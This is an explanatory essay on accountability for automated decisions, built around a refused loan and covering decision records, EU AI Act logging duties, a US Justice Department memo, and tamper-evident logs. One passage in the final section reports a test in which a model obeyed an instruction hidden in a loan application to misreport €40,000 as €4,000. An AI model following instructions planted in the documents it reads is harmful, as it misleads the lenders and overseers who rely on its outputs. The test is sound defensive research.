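# Accountability for automated decisions: technical evidence of non-compliance and the responsibility of providers

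## What accountability for an automated decision requires

Accountability for automated decisions means that an organisation has to explain, and answer for, the decisions about people that it makes with software. The subject draws on law, public administration and computer science, and it has become more important as lenders, employers and public bodies have handed routine judgements to computers. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016) lists loan approvals, welfare decisions, tax audits and visas among the decisions that computer systems now make instead of people. When one of these decisions goes wrong, somebody has to find out what the software did, and the company that runs it usually holds the only records.

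An automated decision is a decision about a person or an organisation that software makes, or that a human bases on the software's output. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a similarly broad definition, which includes decisions where the output was only part of what the human relied on. In European data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies its higher standards only to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a loan officer reads a score and then clicks "refuse", the decision is automated under the broad definition. Under the GDPR, lawyers can argue about how much the officer's own judgement contributed, and so about whether the decision was solely automated.

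Most disputes involve six roles. The provider is the company that develops or supplies the system, or a component of it, as a product or service. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions about people, and the affected person is whoever the decision concerns. An auditor examines the system or its records and reports the findings, but usually cannot impose penalties. A regulator enforces a statute or the rules of an industry, and can typically demand information and impose penalties. A court settles disputes through judgments that bind the parties.

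### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a lender for a loan of £8,000. The lender buys credit scores from a vendor. The vendor's software sends her application and three months of her bank transactions to a language model (a program that produces text). A third company, the host, runs the model on its own computers. The model returns a rating of how steady her income is. The vendor's software combines this rating with other figures into a score of 583. The lender's threshold is 600, so it refuses the loan.

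The lender is the deployer. The vendor and the host are both providers, although the vendor is also the host's customer. The applicant knows only the lender's name.

Chains like this one are common. For example, *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how universities buy exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service.

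### Actor and forum

Much of the writing on algorithms takes its definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper about the European Union. The paper describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify what it did. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament or an audit office, can question that explanation and reach a verdict. The actor may then face consequences.

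The definition excludes many things that companies call accountability. A web page about a lender's commitment to fairness does not qualify, because it addresses the general public and nobody in particular can question it. Publishing information is not enough either, because no forum has to examine it, even if it contains what a forum would need. Scholars disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is only volunteering information. But he prefers the milder word "consequences", to avoid excluding ombudsmen, who often obtain redress although many cannot formally punish anyone.

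Technical tools meet only part of this definition. Logs, proofs and tests can supply the explanation and evidence that it is true. They cannot oblige a company to appear before a forum, decide whether a refusal was unlawful, or impose a fine. Kroll and colleagues similarly limit their own proposals, which aim to ensure that evidence exists for later oversight and do not include any particular liability regime. Regulators also depend on technical tools, because even a regulator with ample powers can do little more than take a company's word if it has no means of checking what the company tells it.

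Bovens had public bodies in mind, but the loan decision involves three companies. Maranke Wieringa adapted his model in 2020. In a passage quoted in *Computer Says No* (2021), she describes a "networked account" in which several actors, at different stages of a system's life, each have to explain and justify what they did. These actors must be people or organisations because, as Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues observe in *No One to Blame* (2026), nobody can sue or imprison an AI system. They also argue that some combinations of companies, software and institutions leave no actor who could answer for a decision, however much effort goes into finding one. They draw on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, which is reasonable evidence that scholars and practitioners recognise such cases, but not that the cases are common. The loan is probably not one of them, because the three companies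 are identifiable and the difficulty is showing which of them did what.

### What anyone who alleges a breach has to show

Non-compliance is the breach of a duty set by law, regulation, contract or the provider's own published rules. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who wrote that accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" and applying standards to the conduct in question. For an automated decision, this means establishing what the system did, which rule it broke, and who was responsible.

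The facts have to concern the particular decision. In the loan case, they include the input data, the versions of the vendor's software and the host's model that processed it, the rating, the score, and what the lender did with the score. A general description of the system is not enough. Kroll and colleagues note that even when an authority discloses its rule openly, people can still wonder whether it used that rule in their own case.

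The further facts needed depend on the rule. If the vendor's contract forbids the host to change the model without notice, a list of dates and version numbers may be enough to show whether the host did so. If the complaint is that the score disadvantages women, the applicant's own file will rarely be enough, and someone has to compare the results of many applicants. Other rules concern the process. English courts that review public bodies mostly ask whether the decision-maker considered all the relevant information and no irrelevant information, rather than whether the outcome was right. Cobbe, Lee and Singh point out that a reviewer can examine this from the choice of factors, the training data and the inputs, without understanding how the model works. They propose that any system should be "reviewable", meaning that its records allow this kind of examination, but they do not propose holding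 private lenders to public-law standards.

Responsibility is a separate matter from cause. The income rating might be wrong because the lender passed on incomplete transactions, because the vendor wrote poor instructions for the model, or because the host replaced the model the week before. Within a single company, the law has a workable answer to the problem of "many hands", where so many people contributed that no one of them seems to blame. Bovens explains that courts and regulators often treat the organisation as one actor, so they do not have to find the guilty employee. That does not help them choose between three organisations. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. If courts or regulators choose wrongly, the consequences fall on a company that cannot correct the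 problem.

### Why the provider holds the evidence

Providers hold most of the evidence because they run the software. Cobbe, Veale and Singh explain that customers reach a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another, while the model stays on the provider's infrastructure and under its control. The lender can see the data it sent and the score it received. The vendor can also see its request to the model and the reply. Only the host can know which version of the model produced that reply, and with what settings.

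System prompts, the standing text a company places before each request to steer a model, add to the difficulty. According to *Position is Power* (2025), every company in a chain can add its own prompt, and deployers are often unaware of the others. If the scores begin to disadvantage one group, the vendor cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one, or both together.

The vendor also holds much of the evidence on the other two points. Showing discrimination requires results for thousands of applicants, and the vendor, which serves many lenders, has more of these than any single lender. Showing responsibility requires contracts, test reports and a history of changes, which are internal documents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that companies tend to keep their knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality, so it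 does not reach the organisation that uses the system.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that mattered most to the firms, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the vendors' own assurances about safety, according to a Chinese news report, *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (凤凰网, 2026). The sample was small, about 100 firms, and the firms reported on themselves. If anything, one would expect self-reporting to make firms look better informed than they are.

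Control of the evidence matters more because several kinds of opacity prevent outsiders from seeing into the system. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes corporate and state secrecy, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and a difficulty that comes from machine learning itself. Cobbe, Lee and Singh extend the list to six kinds, which fall into three groups for purposes of proof.

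The familiar kind of opacity is deliberate. In an Australian case, an applicant could not find out how a system had calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the software and intellectual property rights protected it. A company can also conceal something by disclosing so much that the relevant page is lost among thousands. Some secrecy has a good reason. Kroll and colleagues mention the need to protect consumers' data and trade secrets, and the risk that tax cheats will exploit a published audit rule. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact about secret data without revealing the data, are partly meant for such cases.

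Technical opacity remains even after full disclosure. Most people cannot read source code. In machine learning, the code may be of little use even to experts, because it contains the learning method but not the rule that decides cases, which emerges from the data.

The last group is the failure to record. The people who build and run a system do not think to write down what a later investigator will need, which Cobbe, Lee and Singh call "unwitting" opacity. This attracts less attention than secrecy but is arguably worse. A court can order a company to hand over a secret record, and an expert can work through a difficult one, but neither can do much if the record was never made.

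### What each party would ask

The applicant, the regulator and the court would all examine the same refusal, but for different purposes. Bovens calls this the problem of "many eyes", in which each forum wants its own kind of information and applies its own criteria.

| | What did the system do? | Which rule did that break? | Who was responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What information about me led to the refusal, and was it correct? | Did the lender apply the same rule to me as to everyone else? | Who can correct the error and look at my case again? |
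| Regulator | How does the system treat other applicants, and since when? | Does the pattern breach lending, discrimination or data protection rules? | Which company could have prevented this, and what checks did it make? |
| Court | What can the parties prove about this application, and has anyone altered the records? | Did the conduct breach a duty to this applicant? | Whose breach caused the loss, and would she otherwise have got the loan? |

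The applicant needs a page she can understand, the regulator needs data in bulk, and the court needs to know that a small number of records are genuine. A single bundle of documents is therefore unlikely to serve all three.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Two tools from cryptography help with the question of whether records are genuine, and most of the more elaborate techniques depend on them.

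A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and a file that differs by one character gives a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. For example, a decision record might be a single character, 0 for "refused" or 1 for "granted". SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns 0 into a 64-character string that begins 5feceb66, and 1 into one that begins 6b86b273. If the lender gives the regulator the first string on the day of the decision and a year later produces a file that contains a 1, the regulator can hash the file, get the second string, and know that the file is not the original.

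The regulator cannot learn from the comparison who changed the file or why, or whether the original record was true. The comparison also works only because the regulator kept a copy of the hash. If the lender had held the only copy, it could have replaced both the file and the hash. A hash also does not keep a record secret if its contents can be guessed. If there are only two possible answers, anyone with the hash can hash both and see which one matches. Commitments prevent this by mixing in a secret random value.

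A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The signer creates it with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Suppose the host uses RSA, one of the oldest methods. It publishes the numbers 3 and 33, keeps the number 7 secret, and signs a reply to the vendor that has a hash of 5. To sign, the host raises 5 to the power of 7 (78,125), divides by 33 and uses the remainder, 14, as the signature. To check it, the applicant's lawyer raises 14 to the power of 3 (2,744), divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. If the vendor had altered the reply so that its hash became 6, the remainder would not match the hash. These keys are far too small to be safe, since anyone can see that 33 is 3 times 11 and work out the secret 7 from that. Real keys commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits.

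In the loan case, if the host signed its reply, the vendor could not attribute to the host a rating it never gave, and the host would find it hard to deny a rating it did give. The signature would not show whether the rating was sensible or whether the model the host names is the one that ran. A thief who had copied the host's private key could also sign in its name, so a court may want to know who had access to the key.

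## What a decision record must contain and who must keep it

Hashes and signatures can protect only what has been recorded. If the host signed the income rating but nobody saved the instructions behind it, the signature does not help an investigator who suspects the instructions. An organisation therefore has to decide what to keep before any dispute arises. Cobbe and colleagues propose reviewability as a method for making that decision.

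### Recording the whole process

The method divides a system's life into four stages. Commissioning covers the reasons for wanting the system, the assessment of its risks and the purchase of its parts. Model building runs from data collection to testing. Decision-making is the system's daily use, including what happens to people afterwards. Investigation covers audits and disclosures to outsiders. At each stage, the organisation works out who might have to account for what, and to whom, then chooses records that would support that account.

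The lender's commissioning records would include its reasons for buying scores, its risk assessment and its contract with the vendor. The contract is especially important because a lender without a contractual right to inspect the vendor's records may be unable to get them later.

Much of what a reviewer needs to know about the model-building stage is which choices people made and why. Someone at the vendor decided to treat a steady income as a sign that a person will repay. Cobbe and colleagues give the similar example of using grade averages as an imperfect measure of student success. If the vendor recorded why it chose steady income and which alternatives it rejected, a reviewer can question the choice.

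A note that a model "passed fairness testing" is likewise of little use unless it specifies which definition of fairness was used. Cobbe and colleagues recall the dispute over an American system for predicting reoffending. Critics called it biased because, among defendants who committed no further offence, it had rated black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. The developers replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. In practice no system can satisfy both definitions at once.

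For the decision-making stage, Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what happened, because daily practice often differs from written procedures. A requirement that loan officers read the transactions before refusing a loan is not evidence that a particular officer did so. At the investigation stage, the organisation records what it disclosed, to whom and why, and who had access to the audit files.

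Much research has focused instead on explaining how models reach their outputs. Such an explanation might show the applicant that irregular deposits lowered her rating, but not that the lender had sent only two of the three months of transactions or had raised its threshold the week before. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often begin outside the model, in its purpose or in the assumptions of the people who use it. Explanations also shift work onto affected people, who have to understand a model before they can dispute its output. The researchers still consider explanations worth recording, and object only to relying on them alone.

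The opposite mistake is to record everything. This adds storage costs, and the excess material can hide the few messages that matter even when the company means to help. Bulk records can also look complete when they are not, and a gap may lead an investigator to blame the wrong party. Suppose the host updated its model on 2 March and the vendor rewrote its instructions the same day. If the logs include only the host's change, the investigator will probably blame the host. Recording everything also threatens privacy, since three months of bank transactions reveal a great deal about a person, and every extra copy may leak or be sought by the police.

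Cobbe and colleagues want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will read them. These criteria are sensible, but they leave a lot to the judgement of an organisation that may later be a defendant. A vendor could decide, in good faith or out of self-interest, that keeping its old instructions would be disproportionate. The framework doesn't rule this out because it sets no minimum list of fields.

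### The refused loan, field by field

A minimum list is easier to draw up for one decision than for systems in general. Many systems that use a language model also look up documents and add them to the prompt, so suppose the vendor's software adds a page from the vendor's guide to irregular income. A full record of the refusal, with invented details, might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Question that becomes unanswerable without it |
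|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The application for £8,000 and 212 bank transactions from December to February, exactly as the lender sent them | Was the information about her correct and complete? |
| Model version and settings | The host's release of 2 March, with a randomness setting of 0.2 | Did the host change the model shortly before the refusal? |
| Prompt | The full text of the vendor's instructions, version 12, and anything the host added | Did someone tell the model to mark down freelance income? |
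| Retrieved documents | Page 4 of the vendor's guide to irregular income, version 7 | Did the model receive an outdated or irrelevant page? |
| Model output | An income rating of 2 out of 5 | Did the error arise in the model or in the later calculation? |
| Post-processing | 310 points for repayment history, 173 for existing debts and 50 for each rating point, making 583 | How much did the rating affect the score? |
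| Threshold | 600, under a lending policy in force since 1 March | Did the lender hold her to the same standard as other applicants? |
| Human intervention | An officer saw the score but not the transactions, and confirmed the refusal after 20 seconds | Did a person exercise any judgement? |
| Time | Request at 10:14:07 on 9 March, reply at 10:14:11, refusal at 16:40 | Which versions and policies applied at that moment? |
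| Outcome | Refusal, and a letter of 10 March that gave "affordability" as the reason | What did the lender do with the score, and what did it tell her? |

The post-processing entry shows how much the decision depended on the language model's rating. With a rating of 3, her score would have been 633 and she would have got the loan. So anything that could have lowered the rating by one point, such as a missing month of transactions or a badly worded instruction, could have changed the outcome. Without the formula, nobody could tell whether the rating was decisive.

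Prompts and retrieved documents are easy to leave out of a decision record. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) mention inputs, outputs, versions, timestamps and human steps, but not prompts or retrieved documents. Retraining a conventional credit model usually leaves some trace, but an employee can change a prompt by editing one sentence, and the previous wording is lost unless the software saves it.

The record must also include the model's reply. A language model with some randomness in its settings can give different replies to the same request, and the host may have withdrawn the March release by the time anyone investigates. Even if running the request again produced a rating of 3, that would not prove the model returned a 3 on 9 March.

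### Record sufficiency

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a stricter test for a single record. A record is sufficient if it is true and if someone using only the record and the material it refers to can explain the decision, see how far anyone may rely on it, reproduce it and challenge it. If nobody can reproduce the decision, the record can still meet that requirement by stating this and explaining why.

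Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses, and a record has to answer all of them. Brandes justifies each question by taking a record that answers only the other nine and asking which of the four uses becomes impossible. The last column of the table applies a similar removal test.

The technical fields of the loan record cover about half of the ten items: what somebody asserted, on what material, who decided, under which rule, and with what result. The rest need extra entries. One should explain why the matter was open to doubt. Comparing 583 with 600 is mechanical, but judging whether an income is steady is not. Another should state that the applicant's score fell below one lender's threshold and that this does not prove she cannot repay, since another lender might read the refusal that way. The record should also list the conditions on which the refusal depends, such as complete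 transactions, and note that anyone can repeat the addition but perhaps nobody can repeat the rating. Finally, it should state where and on what grounds she can object.

Reviewability covers a whole process, so a reviewer may have to assemble material from several stages. Brandes wants the decision-maker to write a single record at the time, from which a reader can understand the decision. The concern about timing comes from administrative law. In 2020, the US Supreme Court limited review of an agency's action to the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and treated later justifications as suspect. One of Brandes's automatic checks therefore flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision.

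Neither approach replaces the other. A sufficient record of the loan would show how the vendor reached 583, but a reviewer would need the model-building records to learn whether the vendor had ever tested its system for discrimination against women.

Software can check only part of what Brandes asks for. Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records and put one defect in each copy. A standard format check caught all 51 copies that lacked a required section but missed the other 113, which had defects such as an empty answer or a rule that relied on unlisted evidence. It also accepted a record with all 19 answer fields blank. Three further checks caught the remaining defects, but Brandes designed both the checks and the defects, so the results don't show how well the checks would work on real records.

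Two other records passed every check. In one, Brandes had rewritten a dissenting vote as agreement, which nobody could discover without a separate log that the decision-maker had not written. The other record was truthful, but the decision was wrong because a system had applied a rule about changes made after a clinical trial began to a change made before the trial. A reader could find this mistake by applying the rule to the evidence in the record.

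Brandes also examined 25 notices that online platforms had filed in a public EU database after restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, although the form has a field for that explanation. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the field for the facts it relied on. The sample is small, 23 of the notices came from one day, and a language model graded them before Brandes checked the grades. Even so, the notices suggest that lawmakers cannot get useful records just by making a field compulsory.

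Employees may also falsify records. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which one respondent described staff changing records in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards. A tamper-evident log could expose such changes, but not an entry that was false from the start.

### Who must keep logs under the EU AI Act

The main European duties to log what AI systems do are in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for credit assessment, recruitment and law enforcement. According to the law firm Cooley, the Act covers companies that place AI on the EU market or whose AI produces output for use there. It would not normally cover a British lender with a British applicant, so suppose that a lender in Dublin uses the same vendor and host.

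Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The vendor, as provider of the scoring system, must build this in. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These include the time of each use and the input data that led to a match. A credit-scoring vendor could therefore arguably comply without saving its prompts.

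Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the automatic logs under its control, and Article 26 requires the same of the lender, as deployer. Both must keep their logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A bank keeps its logs with the documents that financial services law requires.

The host supplies only a component, so neither article obliges it to keep logs of the scoring system. Article 25 does require the vendor and the host to agree in writing on what information and technical access the host will provide. The vendor may never learn which model version produced each reply unless it asks for that information.

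Six months is a short time to keep evidence of this kind. An applicant may suspect discrimination only after meeting other people with the same experience, and a regulator may need years of decisions to show a pattern. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises certain AI systems, can act for up to five years after an infringement. A company that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum would have deleted them four and a half years before that power expired.

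The AI Office may order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance, according to the EUR-Lex text of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act. Such an order cannot restore logs that the company has already deleted. It would also rarely help with a loan decision, because national authorities remain mainly responsible for financial institutions.

The duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start for credit scoring on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation entered into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI inside products such as toys and medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

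The amendment did not change the wording of the three articles, but it allows the Commission to limit particular duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for AI in products, where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and the limits.

Older systems may stay exempt for longer. Cooley explains that if a company lawfully places one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep supplying the same type and model without new obligations until the design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore launch early and postpone logging. Lawyers will probably argue about whether replacing the language model inside a scoring system counts as a significant change.

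### The unfinished logging standards

Cooley attributes the postponement mainly to late technical standards, since companies would otherwise have had to show compliance without finished benchmarks. Standards matter a good deal for logging because Article 12 leaves much unspecified.

Two logging standards are in preparation. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970, which StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes as covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems. The European one is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part deals with logging. The framework went out in draft to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft, that both standards served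 Article 12 and that neither was finished.

The European version of ISO/IEC 24970 may take longer. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gave 14 June 2027 as the publication date, but the entry is from the comment stage and may be outdated. If the standard is published then, companies will have less than six months to adapt their software before the duties for credit scoring begin.

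### The US Justice Department memorandum

On 3 December 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on compliance programmes, which are companies' internal arrangements for preventing and detecting misconduct. The guidance covers companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". When prosecutors investigate a company, they consider the quality of its compliance programme in deciding whether to bring charges.

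In the memorandum, Attorney General Todd Blanche tells prosecutors to check whether they could establish from a company's records what its AI did, what instructions and warnings people gave, and what those people decided and did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, illustrates this with an AI agent (a program that acts by itself) that reprices a supplier contract, emails the other party and books the order overnight. Prosecutors may ask whether independent staff could reconstruct what such an agent did across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve the evidence once an investigation begins.

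The DOJ memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure, according to its cover page, as quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). A company that ignores the memorandum breaks no rule, but if its records are poor, it may struggle to persuade a prosecutor that its controls worked. Technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" are not enough by themselves. However, prosecutors may give a company credit for a serious programme that failed to prevent misconduct, and weak controls do not prove criminal intent under most statutes.

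The definition of AI covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which includes credit scoring. But the guidance would matter little to most people who are refused a loan, because it concerns federal enforcement, mainly criminal, and gives applicants no right to see anything.

Blanche says prosecutors should examine a company's choice to use zero data retention, asking whether it was reasonable given the risks of the use and whether the company kept other evidence. Under zero data retention, the model's provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by provider. Robinson says it remains to be seen how choices that companies make to comply with privacy law will be treated.

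The vendor in the loan case would have good reason to want zero data retention from the host, because it sends the host people's bank transactions. The vendor could save each prompt and reply on its own computers instead, but an investigator who doubted that copy would have nothing from the host to compare it with. As a compromise, the host could delete the text and keep a hash of each prompt and reply, with the time and the model version.

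## How logs are built so that tampering shows

If the host keeps its hashes in an ordinary log, anyone with administrator access can replace a hash, and the log will show no sign of the change. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026), a proposed format for records of what AI agents do, gives this as a reason for someone other than the operator to hold the records. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reviewed the official documentation of eleven products that trace the behaviour of AI systems and found that none offered a cryptographic check against later changes to the stored traces.

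A regulator could detect any change to a vendor's decision records by keeping a hash of each one, but a busy vendor produces thousands of records a day. Cryptographers have found ways to represent a whole log with one 32-byte hash, so outsiders need to store very little.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, writes the rule as

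hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ is its hash, and ‖ means that one string follows the other. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value.

A toy hash shows the effect. It multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the new score, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the vendor logs three scores, starting with the applicant's 583, and later changes her score to 613 so that the lender appears to have refused someone who passed its threshold of 600.

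| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Score after the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 583 | 1 | 613 | 31 |
| 2 | 640 | 68 | 640 | 77 |
| 3 | 571 | 87 | 571 | 80 |

If the vendor changes only the score, an auditor who recomputes the first hash gets 31 where the log has 1. If the vendor corrects that hash too, the mismatch moves to the second entry. The vendor can quickly remove every mismatch by recomputing the chain to the end, but this changes the final hash from 87 to 80. Anyone who kept the original final hash can tell that the log was altered.

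The toy hash has only 97 possible values, so it is easy to find two different logs with the same final hash. For a real hash function, *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that this is about as hard as breaking the function itself. Suppose two different logs of equal length end in the same hash and are compared backwards from the end. At each step the outputs match. Either the inputs match too, and the comparison moves back one entry, or two different inputs have given the same output. Because the logs differ somewhere, the comparison must eventually reach such a pair, and nobody knows a practical way to construct one.

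*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested a chain of this kind by editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries in 2,000 trials. The check detected every change. This result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software has no obvious bugs. Recording took about 22 microseconds per entry, and checking 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds.

A plain hash chain does not by itself reveal that its newest entries have been deleted. If the vendor deletes the last ten entries, the remaining links are intact and the shorter log passes the check. Only someone who kept a record of the old final hash or the number of entries can detect the deletion.

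### Merkle trees

An auditor who checks one refusal against the final hash of a chain has to work through every later entry, handling other applicants' records or at least a hash of each. A Merkle tree avoids this by arranging the hashes in pairs.

In a log of eight records with hashes A to H, the software hashes A and B together to get AB, and does the same for the other pairs to get CD, EF and GH. It then combines these into ABCD and EFGH, and combines those two into a single hash called the root. To give an inclusion proof, which shows that a record is in the log, the vendor supplies the record and some of these hashes. For the third record, the hashes are D, AB and EFGH. The auditor hashes the record to get C, combines it with D to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH. If the result equals the root, the record is in the log.

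Proving that one refusal is in a log of eight records takes three hashes, because halving eight three times leaves one. For a log of 1,048,576 records, or 2 to the power of 20, the proof takes 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes, in addition to the record and its position. Doubling the number of records adds one hash, or 32 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains every record in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log had four records on Monday, with the root ABCD, and eight on Tuesday. The vendor supplies the hash EFGH, and the auditor combines it with Monday's root and checks whether the result matches Tuesday's root. If the vendor had altered one of the first four records, it could not feasibly find a hash that passes this check. Other log sizes can require more hashes, but the number grows as slowly as for inclusion proofs.

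These structures predate the current interest in AI. Seyedkazemi Ardebili credits Crosby and Wallach with efficient versions of both proofs, and credits Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, with using them across the internet. The structures also take little computing time. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds. Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, checked a log of 100 million entries in a little over four minutes on a laptop.

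### Signing keys that change

The vendor can sign each root so that it cannot later deny having issued that root. But anyone who steals the signing key could rewrite an old part of the log and sign the new version. Forward-secure logging limits the damage by regularly replacing the secret key and destroying the old one.

In a simple version, each day's key is the hash of the previous day's key, and the software uses it to compute a seal for every entry. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so someone who breaks in on 20 March can forge entries from that day on but cannot recover the key of 9 March, when the vendor scored the applicant. An auditor who was given the first key can derive all the later ones and check every seal. Because that auditor could also forge seals, some schemes use signatures instead, with a private key that changes every day and a single public key that can check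 every signature.

The protection depends on the vendor destroying its old keys. A vendor that intends to cheat can keep copies, so the method works against thieves and employees who turn dishonest later, but not against a company that planned the fraud from the beginning. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that NovaFabric's seals have the same weakness, since whoever holds the key can seal a false record and no later check will find it.

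### Outside witnesses

The way to guard against a dishonest key holder is to store the roots where it cannot alter them. Suppose the vendor sends its root to a regulator and a timestamping service every midnight. Each of these witnesses receives 32 bytes a day, less than 12 kilobytes a year, and learns nothing about any applicant.

On 1 April the vendor changes the score recorded on 9 March from 583 to 613. If the log held 1,048,576 records on the night of 9 March, the vendor has to recompute the hash of the altered record and the 20 hashes above it, ending with the root. The new root does not match the one the witnesses received that night. If the vendor instead presents the altered record with the old root, the inclusion proof fails.

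A more ambitious vendor could keep two logs. The regulator gets one from which several hundred refused women are missing, while the applicant's lawyer gets one that includes her refusal. Both logs pass every internal check, because each has its own chain, tree and signed root. Cryptographers call this equivocation. (Kao uses "non-equivocation" for something narrower, that two logs cannot share a final hash, which does not stop a vendor from having two final hashes.)

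The lawyer and the regulator can expose the deception by comparing roots. Two different roots for the same date, both signed by the vendor, prove misconduct even if nobody can tell which log is true. If they never compare roots, the deception goes undetected, so some systems have witnesses sign the roots too. A witness signs a root only after a consistency proof links it to the last root it signed. Auditors reject any root without enough witness signatures, so the vendor would need accomplices among the witnesses to carry out the deception.

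Witnesses do not protect against changes that the vendor makes before it publishes a root. If the root is due at midnight, the vendor has almost fourteen hours to rewrite a score recorded at ten in the morning. In the system Shaw tested, up to several hundred recent entries at a time had no signed root covering them yet.

Many of the 2026 designs do not publish roots externally. Arslan designed a way to do so but did not build it, and Nakrani left it to future work. In *AGTP-LOG* (IETF, 2026), another draft format, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so that an AI agent cannot forge its own history. This helps against a misbehaving agent, but it would not stop a vendor that runs both the agent and the platform from forging that history.

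### False and missing entries

Sealing protects whatever the software wrote, true or false. Arslan tested Janus, a system that controls and logs AI agents, on a simulated lending desk with a limit of €5,000 per loan. One of the fifty invented applications was for €40,000 but contained an instruction to report the amount as €4,000, and the language model that read it did so. A second model recommended refusal, but only because the application gave no purpose for the loan. When Arslan replaced the second model with a program that approved everything, Janus allowed a payment of €4,000. Janus had applied its rules correctly to a false amount, which went into the log with a valid signature.

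Missing entries are harder to find because there is nothing to examine. Numbering entries reveals a gap only if the missing event received a number. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a model or tool. However, it covered on average only about 65% of the evidence streams specified for ten scenarios, because it did not yet capture some kinds of event.

Some events go unrecorded because of where the logging code sits. *Decision Records* (B, 2026) points out that a log written only when something happens does not record a permission that nobody used. If a manager authorised an exception for the applicant and the loan officer ignored it, such a log would contain only the refusal. Another draft, which Shaw quotes, says that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record.

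An auditor therefore needs a second source. For instance, the lender has invoices for the scores it bought in March. If the vendor's log contains fewer scores than the vendor billed for, some are missing.

### Receipts, and no decision without a record

Crashes are a more ordinary cause of missing entries. To save time, many systems answer first and write the log afterwards. If the computer fails in between, the lender has a score that the vendor has no record of. Beshane argues that no system can answer before the record is safely on disk and also guarantee that the record will survive. In an earlier paper, Beshane had described a fast design that logged in the background, but the released prototype did not reproduce the reported performance, and Beshane rebuilt the system around this constraint.

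The rebuilt system returns a signed receipt with each decision. The receipt identifies the decision's record and shows whether that record had been written to disk. If the lender included the receipt with its refusal letter, the applicant could later demand the record and an inclusion proof. If the vendor could not produce them, it would have to explain why it had signed the receipt. Receipts can therefore prove some omissions, but only for decisions that received one.

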